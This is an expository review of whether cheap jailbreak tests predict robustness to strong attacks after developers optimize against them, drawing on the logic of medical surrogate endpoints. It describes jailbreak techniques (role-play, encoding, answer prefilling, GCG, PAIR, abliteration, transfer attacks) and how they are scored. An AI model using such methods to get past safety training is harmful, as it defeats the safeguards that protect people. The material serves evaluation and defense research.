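# Whether cheap jailbreak metrics still predict robustness after developers optimize them

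## The problem: a cheap test standing in for an expensive one

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training aims to prevent. Developers measure resistance to jailbreaks by attacking their own models and counting how often the attacks work. The strongest attacks take so much computing time or expert labor that running them after every change is rarely practical, so developers use tests that require less of both.

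Medical researchers have long made the same kind of substitution. A trial that waits for strokes or deaths can last for years, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure. Statisticians have developed methods for telling when this is safe. These methods are relevant to jailbreak tests because a cheap test may track real robustness across today's models but stop tracking it once developers use the test to steer training.

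### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak can be ordinary text. The attacker takes a request the model would refuse and hides it in a role-play, encodes it, or adds an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eleven known techniques on eight openly downloadable models. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12% to 15% for encoding tricks and other surface changes to the request.

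Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. In the simplest form, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. In adversarial training, the developer also generates attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Circuit breaker training disrupts the patterns of internal activity that lead to a harmful answer. Developers can also add separate classifiers around the model. In its September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes trained refusals and system-level classifiers as layers of one defense.

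The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer:

ASR = (requests on which the attack obtains a harmful answer) / (requests tried)

An attack that gets harmful answers to 40 of 200 requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. A lower ASR means the model is more robust, as does a higher refusal rate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

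Attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how the tester counts successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on any one attempt will draw at least one in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same model facing the same attack can therefore score 1% or 98%, depending on whether the tester counts a single attempt or any success among many. They reached an ASR of 83% with no jailbreak at all, by sending plain requests to one model fifty times each at a high randomness setting.

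People cannot read answers by the thousand, so a judge, usually a classifier or a second language model, decides which ones are harmful. Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. Those error rates cannot hold across their whole benchmark, because such a judge would flag about 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe, and theirs flagged only 18.65% of the answers given under attack. The judge's accuracy evidently depends a good deal on which answers it scores. When the same requests were sent without an attack, the judge flagged 11.08% of the answers, so part of an ASR may come from requests that the model would have answered anyway.

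### What a strong attack costs

To jailbreak a well-defended model, an attacker has to find wording that works against that specific model. The number of possible wordings is enormous, and for each one the attacker tries, the model has to answer and the judge has to assess the answer. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) measured how much work this takes. It combined six attack methods into one simulated strong attacker. One method, GCG, appends a string of characters to the request and adjusts it step by step using the model's gradients. Another, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request based on earlier failures.

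Together the six methods produced 727 prompts for each harmful request. Beyer and colleagues counted the attack as successful if two separate classifiers agreed that the answer to any of the 727 was harmful. Each request took an average of 1,731 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI processor, which comes to about 144 hours, or six days, for all 300 of their requests on one model. A developer who wanted to find the most robust of twenty checkpoints (snapshots of the model taken during training) would need about 120 processor-days to run this attack on all of them.

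Testing by human experts is expensive too, and becomes more so as defenses improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though the institute's testers discovered vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Even these specialist testers left for a later edition the attacks that search for weaknesses in a live target, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

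The simplest fast test is direct prompting, which sends the harmful request unaltered and judges one answer. It takes about a second per request, or roughly five minutes for 300. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer, typically words of agreement, and lets the model continue. An embedding-space attack alters the vectors that represent words inside the model instead of searching for words, and takes about five seconds per request. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting ranked existing models in nearly the same order as the strong attacks did, and they propose using such tests to compare models and to pick promising checkpoints during safety training.

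### Blood pressure and strokes

Medical researchers call this kind of measurement a surrogate endpoint. They use it in trials in place of the outcomes that matter to patients, which are feeling better, functioning better or living longer. Blood pressure is the standard example. A nurse can measure it in minutes, while a trial that counts strokes needs many patients and long follow-up. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) collected 18 randomized trials that compared blood-pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment. The largest enrolled 17,354 people and followed them for an average of five years. Across the trials, larger falls in blood pressure tended to go with larger reductions in stroke.

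Because of evidence like this, the FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts lower systolic blood pressure as a stand-in for fewer strokes, so trials of new drugs can be smaller and shorter. Between 2010 and 2012, it approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of such stand-ins, called surrogate endpoints. But it warns that even a validated surrogate can mislead, usually because the treatment has other effects that the surrogate doesn't measure.

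In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), DeMets, Psaty and Fleming repeat an old warning from their field that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They require both that a surrogate correlate strongly with the outcome and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate fully capture its net effect on the outcome. They add that validation for one drug or class of drugs may not carry over to others.

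The correspondence with model training runs as follows.

| Role | Medicine | Model training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A drug | A change to a model, such as a round of safety training |
| Comparison | Similar patients without the drug | The same model without the change |
| Proxy (S) | Blood pressure | ASR on a cheap test |
| Target (Y) | Stroke | ASR of strong attackers |
| One trial | One drug tested against placebo | One training change tested against the unchanged model |
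| Individual cases | Patients | Harmful requests |

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same arrangement to products built on language models in general, treating each product change as a trial. The comparison with stroke prevention is inexact in one respect, because some attackers are adaptive, meaning that they change method in response to the defense, and stroke prevention has no equivalent.

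### Ranking models and judging changes

Let S be the proxy, the ASR on the cheap test, and let Y be the target, the ASR that strong attackers reach. An intervention is a change that a developer makes to a model. Its treatment effects are the differences it causes in S and in Y, compared with the same model without it:

ΔS = S(with the intervention) − S(without it)

ΔY = Y(with the intervention) − Y(without it)

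Since a lower ASR is better, a negative effect is an improvement.

In an invented example, four existing models have S of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 12% on the cheap test and Y of 30%, 50%, 70% and 98% on the expensive one, so the cheap test ranks them perfectly. A developer then gives the third model another round of safety training, and its S falls from 2% to 0.5%. The new version may be as robust as the first model, with Y down from 70% to about 30%. But the training may have taught the model only to refuse requests in the plain wording that the cheap test uses, in which case Y could still be 70%. The ranking of the four original models is consistent with either result.

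A metric can rank today's models well and still fail to show whether the next training change helped. The central question is whether, when an intervention lowers S, the developer can infer that Y has fallen too, and by how much. This matters in practice because, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, people routinely use ASR comparisons to claim that a mitigation made a system safer.

Schultzberg notes that the usual checks on an evaluation don't connect a change in the score to a change in the outcome. One tests whether the judge agrees with people about individual answers, and another tests whether the evaluation ranks different models as people would.

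Two quantities can be associated across cases or across treatment effects. Association across cases means that patients with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, or that models with a lower S have a lower Y. Association across treatment effects means that drugs that lower blood pressure more also prevent more strokes, or that training changes that lower S more also lower Y more.

Detecting the second kind requires data on Y, not just more careful measurement of S. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) makes this point about medical chatbots. In a study the paper reanalyzes, language models named the right condition in 95% of cases when given complete written descriptions, but the figure was 34% when members of the public consulted the models in a randomized trial. Raman and colleagues argue that some of the assumptions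 linking a benchmark to real outcomes cannot be tested with any benchmark, however well made.

### Reporting a metric, selecting by it and training on it

How far S can be trusted may also depend on how the developer uses it. The developer might only report S, measuring a finished model and publishing the score without changing the model. The developer might instead select by S, producing several candidates, such as checkpoints from one training run, and keeping the one with the lowest score. Or the developer might train on S, using the score, or the prompts and judge behind it, to update the model's weights.

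Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains how selecting among a model's outputs differs from updating its weights. Selection can only return outputs the unmodified model already produced, although a larger pool is more likely to contain one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Weight updates can make the model regularly show behavior that was extremely unlikely before. Much the same should hold for choosing among checkpoints. Wahi does not conclude that training is always riskier, since a small change is enough to exploit a flaw close to what the model already does.

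Selecting candidates by their score on a small test can backfire even when nothing has been trained on that score. *The Little Scientist* (2026) scored candidate solutions to a genomics task on a small synthetic test and on a larger benchmark. In one pool, which included badly flawed candidates, the more candidates were drawn, the worse the one that scored best on the small test did on the benchmark. There was no such decline in a second pool that lacked the badly flawed candidates.

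This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strongly optimizing a proxy can stay useful, become useless or do harm, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

In practice, developers can end up using a test meant to measure robustness to improve it. Once a benchmark's prompts are public, any developer can train on them, which is partly why Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private. Developers can also use their own test sets this way, drawing on jailbreaks that testers found last year to develop this year's fixes. For Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

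## How well cheap metrics predict attack results across existing models

A cheap metric has to predict the results of strong attacks on existing models before it is worth asking whether it still does so once developers train models to improve it. The most direct evidence comes from a February 2025 study by Beyer and colleagues, which compared three cheap metrics with a set of compute-intensive attacks on the same 33 open-weight models. Researchers have since covered more models and tried other metrics, including some based on a model's internal activity.

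### Three cheap tests and one expensive one

The cheap tests require different kinds of access. Anyone who can send the model a request can use direct prompting. Prefilling requires control over how the answer begins, which some companies allow on models they host. An embedding-space attack requires the model's weights, so most real attackers can't use it, but a developer testing its own model can.

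The expensive test combined six attack methods.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adjusts an appended string step by step, using gradients | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | Uses a language model trained to write GCG-style strings | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Inserts the request into templates that people wrote | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Mutates and recombines human-written prompts | 100 |
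| BEAST | Extends an appended string piece by piece, keeping the most promising versions | 40 |
| PAIR | Uses a second language model to rewrite the request after failures | 25 |

Researchers usually test only the final prompt from a GCG or BEAST search. Beyer and colleagues also tested every intermediate prompt, which makes the attack stronger and slower. Each model generated one answer per prompt, using the most probable word at each step. Across 33 models and 300 requests, this came to about 7.2 million attempts.

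The six attacks together took about half an hour per request. Direct prompting and prefilling were roughly 1,700 times faster, and the embedding-space attack about 350 times faster. Nearly all the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, though Mistral Nemo and Phi-4 are somewhat larger. The target, Y, is the combined ASR of the six attacks; whether these automated methods fairly represent real attackers is a separate question.

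### Good rankings and poor straight lines

Beyer and colleagues summarized the agreement between S and Y with three coefficients. Each equals 1 for perfect agreement and is near 0 when there is no relation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to the models' ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between them. Kendall's compares the models two at a time:

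τ = (pairs that S and Y put in the same order − pairs they put in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The rank results across six model families were as follows.

| Proxy | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.94 | 0.83 | about 92% |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | about 87% |
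| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | about 81% |

The match between the two lower rows and their proxies is inferred from Beyer and colleagues' judgment that prefilling was generally the weakest of the three. The last column is derived from Kendall's coefficient.

Direct prompting, the simplest test, ranked the models best but did much worse on Pearson's coefficient. Among variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct, it again ranked the models at least as well as the other proxies did, but its Pearson coefficient of 0.62 was lower than theirs. The study's headline figures, a Pearson coefficient of 0.87 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.94, probably describe two different tests, because the 0.94 belongs to direct prompting, and Beyer and colleagues call its Pearson coefficient across families small. The figures in the later workshop version are 0.86 and 0.97, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

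Direct prompting fits a line badly because its ASR was generally below 5%, except on models so weak that the expensive attacks succeeded almost every time. The models that differ most in Y therefore have similar values of S, and S varies widely only among models whose Y is already near its maximum.

The invented example from the previous section, with S of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 12% and Y of 30%, 50%, 70% and 98%, has the same shape. Its Spearman coefficient is 1, but the best-fitting straight line predicts a Y of 46% for the first model (actually 30%), 53% for the third (actually 70%) and slightly more than 100% for the fourth. A developer could use such a test to tell which of two models is more robust, but would need a curve fitted to much more data to estimate how much more robust it is.

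The target scores also depend on the software that runs the attacks. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox for this kind of testing, reports errors in how existing tools convert text into tokens. Correcting these errors raised the measured ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, weights and requests. If an error weakens an attack more on some models than on others, it can change how the models rank on Y, and therefore how well every proxy appears to predict that ranking.

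### When the score is close to zero

A robust model answers very few plain harmful requests, so a short test may find no harmful answers. Suppose that model A answers 0.5% of such requests and model B answers 2%. If a developer sends each model 50 requests, and the results are independent, A has about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of giving no harmful answers and B has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰). Both models score zero 28% of the time. Overall, the test puts the two models in the right order 55% of the time, ties them 36% of the time and reverses them 9% of the time. With 300 requests per model, it gets the order right about 94% of the time.

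This agrees with what Beyer and colleagues found when they varied the number of requests. The embedding-space attack ranked models better below 50 requests, because it succeeds often enough to give scores well above zero, while direct prompting ranked them better at 50 or more. Prefilling and the embedding-space attack had a better linear fit than direct prompting at every number of requests.

They expect the required number of requests to grow as models become more robust. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 requests, a developer can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the developer would have to send about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer. The computing time would still be trivial, but the usual test sets contain fewer than 3,000 distinct and clearly harmful requests. A month after the proxy study,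 *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) listed small datasets among the sources of noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly.

As safety training pushes scores toward zero, the test becomes less informative. If two late checkpoints both score zero, a developer learns almost nothing about which is more robust, even if nobody has trained on the test.

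*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences between models that such zeros can hide. Four models all scored 0% on 100 plain harmful requests when each gave its single most probable answer. The researchers then estimated how much probability each model assigned to harmful answers, rather than collecting more answers. They built a tree of likely openings, following up to two options at each of eight steps, had a language model judge the end of every branch, and added up the probability of the harmful branches. The average was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B.

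A finer measurement of responses to plain requests still did not fully predict results under attack. When Kapoor and colleagues wrapped the requests in 18 jailbreak templates and took the worst template for each request, the two Qwen models reached about 0.91, Mistral 0.78 and Llama only 0.14. Mistral was therefore somewhat better than the Qwen models under attack, although it had looked about fifty times worse on plain requests. Four models are too few to overturn a ranking result from 33, but they show that a low score on plain requests can have two separate defects. The test may be too coarse to tell models apart, and the quantity it measures may rank them differently from the attacks.

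### What different models and successive checkpoints can show

Most of Beyer and colleagues' evidence compares different systems. A Llama model and a Mistral model differ in their data, their makers and the effort that went into safety training. A company that works hard on safety will probably lower both S and Y, through several kinds of training at once. That is enough to produce a high correlation, even if some of those kinds of training affect only S. Both scores also use the same 300 requests and the same two classifiers, so a classifier error on a request can push both scores in the same direction.

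The checkpoint study comes closer to what a developer needs. Beyer and colleagues applied circuit breaker training to Llama 3 8B Instruct for between 1 and 300 steps, then measured proxy ASR and ensemble ASR on the resulting models. The two fell together, and the relation was generally monotonic and linear for all three proxies. It is unclear whether one proxy did better, because the main text reports significantly higher rank correlations for direct prompting, while a figure caption describes the three proxies as similarly predictive.

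Checkpoints from one training run are not independent interventions, because a model trained for 200 steps has had much the same treatment as one trained for 100, only more of it. Any two quantities that fall steadily during the run will correlate strongly, just as children's height and vocabulary do because both increase with age. The result shows that this recipe lowered both scores on this model, but not whether another recipe that lowers S by the same amount would also lower Y. Testing that requires many different training changes, each compared with the unmodified model.

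The 33 models do include a few such comparisons. Llama 3 8B Instruct appears alongside a circuit breaker version and an adversarially trained version. Llama 2, Phi-3 and Zephyr models appear alongside versions that underwent continuous adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand embedding-space attacks. But Beyer and colleagues correlated the models' scores, not the changes in score from each original model to its modified version.

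The models with continuous adversarial training are especially relevant because their developers trained them against one of the three proxies, embedding-space ASR. If that training had made the proxy less predictive, these models would have a low embedding-space ASR but a higher ensemble ASR than the trend predicts. Beyer and colleagues report no such pattern, but they don't analyze these models separately. They also applied this training to Llama 3 8B Instruct themselves and found that all three proxies stayed highly correlated with the ensemble. This is mildly reassuring, but the run had only four checkpoints, and two unrelated scores would rank four checkpoints in the same order one time in 24.

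### Larger samples and changes to a single model

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to predict a model's attack success rate (ASR) on 2,622 fixed attack prompts from a handful of its answers. They used 79 models from 24 providers, including large commercial ones. A separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that models with similar answers lie close together. A new model's predicted ASR combines the known ASR of its neighbors with its own score on the few prompts it has answered.

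They fitted the method on 50 models and used it to predict results for the other 29, repeating this over 200 random splits. They measured how well it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about 0.25 and perfect identification scores 1. The method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with fifty.

This supports the idea that a little testing reveals a lot about existing models, but the testing only predicted results on a longer test of the same kind, and no attacker adapted to any model. Answers to harmless prompts predicted ASR about as well as answers to a typical harmful category, even though harmless answers cannot measure resistance to an attack. They presumably predict ASR because models with a similar style tend to have had similar training, and a new round of safety training could break that link.

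Helm and colleagues repeated the exercise on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Its ASR ranged from 22% to 80% when only the system prompt changed. Predicting ASR was harder here than across models, with scores of 0.73 from ten prompts and 0.86 from fifty. A developer choosing among versions of one model faces this harder prediction problem.

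In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also changed only the system prompt, but they ran much stronger attacks. They tested seven models with three attacks, including PAIR and AutoDAN. They prepared each attack against a model in its default state, then replayed it after adding an ordinary personality description. Describing a conscientious personality raised one attack's ASR against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. Another personality description lowered AutoDAN's ASR against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%.

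Plain harmful requests drew no harmful answers in any of these conditions. In the previous section's notation, ΔS was zero while ΔY was as large as 56 percentage points. This mismatch may partly reflect the small sample of about 50 requests per condition, since a score of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. Changing a system prompt is also different from training a model, but it is a controlled change to a single model, unlike a comparison between different companies' models.

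### Scores that need no successful attack

Several newer metrics are designed to avoid the problem of zeros by not counting harmful answers. *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) measures the margin by which models favor refusal on synthetic text. Its ranking of eight models was consistent with an attack-based ranking and took a fifth to an eighth of the running time.

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores models without using their answers. It records a model's internal activity just before the model would begin to reply, tracks how that activity changes over a prompt or conversation, and measures how much those changes differ between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, the resulting rankings were highly consistent with those from attacks and took under 1% of the resources to produce. The method also put three versions of one Qwen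 model in the expected order, with a larger difference for the safety-trained version than for the base version or a version with its safety training removed. This test compared versions of a single model, but those versions differed about as much as they could.

Other internal measures rely on a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that distinguishes requests a model will refuse from those it will answer. Park and colleagues fitted such a direction to Llama 2 13B, using 300 attacked requests they had labeled as successful or failed jailbreaks. The model's average position along this direction had a correlation of 0.94 with ASR across six system prompts. On 15 new system prompts of a different kind, the correlation fell to 0.61. Refitting the direction on those prompts raised it to 0.85. The measure evidently reflected some features of the prompts it was fitted on, and fitting it required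 attack results.

Using a score to choose between options is a stricter test of the score than measuring its correlation with results. Kapoor and colleagues compared their probability score with actual answers, sampling 100 for each of 540 request-template combinations per model, and found Spearman correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Choosing the highest-scoring template for each request succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing one at random.

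They then let an automated attacker use the score both to guide its search and to pick its final prompt. The search found a working jailbreak in 38% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, but the prompt picked by score worked in only 18% to 37%. When a judge of the actual answers chose from the same searches instead, it picked a working jailbreak in every run where the search had found one. Because an attacker was doing the optimizing and the two experiments have different baselines, these results do not show that the correlation itself weakened. They do show that a score that is useful for comparing fixed options can be a poor way to pick a winner from candidates already selected for scoring well.

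Training can also change how an internal measure relates to robustness. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defense against abliteration, an attack that finds a model's refusal direction and removes it so that the model stops refusing. The defense trains the model to make this direction hard to find. After training, the direction an attacker would estimate scores 0.488 at separating harmful from harmless requests, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who used this score as a robustness metric would record a collapse in robustness, even though the training was meant to increase it.

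A more flexible linear classifier can still separate the two kinds of request in the defended model. But the same direction also separates them at the first layer of the untrained model, before any processing related to refusal, so it reflects what the requests are about rather than whether the model will refuse them.

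## What counts as real robustness and how it is measured

Robustness to jailbreaks is harder to define and measure than an outcome like deaths in a medical trial. Someone has to decide which answers count as harmful, which requests matter and what the attacker may do. The result then depends on the attacker's skill and budget, whereas a more skilled observer of a medical trial would not find more deaths. Beyer and colleagues' six-attack ensemble reflects one set of choices, and under other choices the same training change can look like a success or a failure.

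### Harmful answers and harmful requests

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that testers should define that probability before estimating it. The definition needs a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as whether the attacker has access to the model's weights.

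The criterion is hard to write because many answers mix refusal with help. Maple and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and, separately, on whether it gives usable help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. So an answer counts if it praises an attack without explaining how to carry it out, or if it condemns the attack and then gives instructions. A developer worried only about weapons instructions might count only the second kind of answer, and would get a different Y from the same answers.

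The choice of requests matters as much, because a high attack success rate shows little about safety when many of the requests are harmless or borderline. Chu and colleagues compared jailbreaks on 160 requests meant to violate companies' usage policies, and models answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. Some of the requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests about political activities and found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly acceptable.

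People can disagree about whether even a single case counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after Anthropic launched it in June 2026, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

### Average attack or best attack

A tester who runs several attacks can average their results or count a request as broken if any attack works. Beyer and colleagues used the second method for each request, then averaged over the requests.

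The choice can reverse a conclusion about safety training. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked the small open model Qwen3 4B and a version given additional safety training by reinforcement learning. They used GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which disguises the request in one of eight preset ways. Each attack had up to ten attempts per request. The last two rows below are calculated from their results.

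| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | +31 points |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | −23 points |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | −3 points |
| Average of the three | 73% | 75% | +2 points |
| Highest of the three | 98% | 83% | −15 points |

The training helped against PAIR, did little against JailBroken and made GCG more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of natural-language attacks, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything people write. Whether the GCG result matters depends partly on whether attackers have the model's weights, which GCG needs. Nobody can run GCG directly against a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but an attacker can optimize strings on an open model and send them to a closed one. When the researchers simulated this with Qwen3 8B as the closed model, the strings worked on 15%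 of requests.

### One attempt or many

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

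The 1% and the 63% in the middle row are both correct, but they describe different attackers.

The formula applies to one request at a time, so a tester can't use it to convert an overall one-attempt ASR into a many-attempt ASR. Suppose two models have a one-attempt ASR of 1%. On the first, every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. On the second, one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. After a hundred attempts per request, the first model's ASR is 63% and the second's is still 1%.

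Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. As they made the models' word choices more random, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. If a training change had the same effect, a one-attempt proxy would stay flat while attackers who tried many times succeeded more often.

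### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its probability. This second condition fails if, for example, the judge errs more often on one model than on the other.

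Their main example is from Huang and colleagues, who reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation reached an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. Huang and colleagues used 49 settings and drew eight answers from each, for 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge assessed it. For GCG, the team ran 500 steps of search and then generated a single answer to the final prompt. The 89% is therefore close to the chance that at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 31% is the chance that a single answer is.

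Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 tries, using prompts from the intermediate steps of its search. Generation Exploitation might still succeed more often, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

The same conditions apply to ΔY, the change in the target that a training change causes. The developer has to use the same criterion, requests and number of attempts before and after the change. If the attacker is adaptive, the developer also has to let it start again with the same budget and optimize new prompts against the new model. Replaying the prompts it optimized against the old model only tests whether the new model resists old attacks. The two tests can give very different results. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks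 broke defenses that had looked nearly perfect in fixed tests.

Human testers complicate the comparison further. They can invent new kinds of attack, which automated methods usually can't, but they also learn as they work, so a team is more experienced when it tests the new model than when it tested the old one. Their effort is measured in hours of expert time, and there is no fixed rate for converting those into hours of computing.

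### Counting the cost of an attack

Two models can both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts even though one is jailbroken on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. Computer security captures this difference with the work factor, the effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues adapt it to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses.

They allow an attack up to λ attempts on each request, stopping at the first success. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens of text takes about 2NL operations, and calculating gradients takes roughly twice as many. An attempt with JailBroken costs one answer from the target model and one reading by the judge. PAIR adds the cost of running its second language model. GCG is far more expensive, because at each step it calculates gradients and tries out 128 candidate strings. For each λ from 1 to 10,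 they then calculate

R(λ) = share of requests broken within λ attempts

C(λ) = average number of operations spent per request by then

Two metrics summarize the risk-compute curve, which plots R against C. The first is the compute needed to reach 50% risk, which is infinite if the attack never succeeds on half the requests. The second, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total compute. As written, that formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per trillion operations, so the calculation presumably divides by compute again.

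The absolute compute figures also need caution. By the stated formula, the 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 trillion operations for a single reading of about 2,000 tokens, but several of the published totals for whole attacks are smaller than that. Comparisons between models under the same attack are probably more reliable.

The ten models were four training stages of Tulu 3 8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, the two versions of Qwen3 4B, and Qwen3 8B. Tulu 3 is especially useful because its developers released the model after each stage. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose results a program can check. The table gives the ASR after ten attempts and, in brackets,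 the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations.

| Stage | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| SFT | 31% (never) | 42% (never) | 50% (52) |
| DPO | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| RLVR | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

Robustness rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then fell, so the finished model was easier to jailbreak than the SFT version two stages earlier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers can weaken careful refusals. A developer who measured robustness only after SFT would overestimate the robustness of the released model.

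The plain ASR shows this reversal too, so the finding doesn't depend on measuring compute. Compute figures add more when attacks differ in how much compute they use, but they are easy to misread. GCG needed twenty times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about fifteen times as many parameters, so every step of the attack takes about fifteen times as much compute even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. Most of the increase comes from running a bigger model. Some is real resistance, since GCG's ASR also fell, from 99% to 73%.

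The curves are most informative when they cross. Under PAIR, the original Qwen3 4B was more robust than the safety-trained version at low budgets and less robust at high ones. The sign of ΔY then depends on the attacker's budget, which a test at a single budget can't show.

An average over requests can hide a similar split. The resources needed to break the safety-trained model with the JailBroken attack varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. For cybercrime requests, the attack was more efficient against the safety-trained model than against the original.

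These budgets are all small. Ten attempts is little effort for a determined attacker, and none of the three attacks adapts to a specific defense.

### Safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks

To separate a model's willingness to answer plain harmful requests from its weakness to disguised ones, the MLCommons benchmark sends every request both as written and inside a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and applied the same criterion and judge to both versions. Each model receives a safety grade for the plain requests and a jailbreak resistance grade for the disguised ones. Apart from the top grade, which requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, the grades compare the model with a fixed reference model. The difference between the two conditions is the Resilience Gap:

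Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Across all eight models the gap was 7.57 percentage points, but it varied widely between kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
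| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

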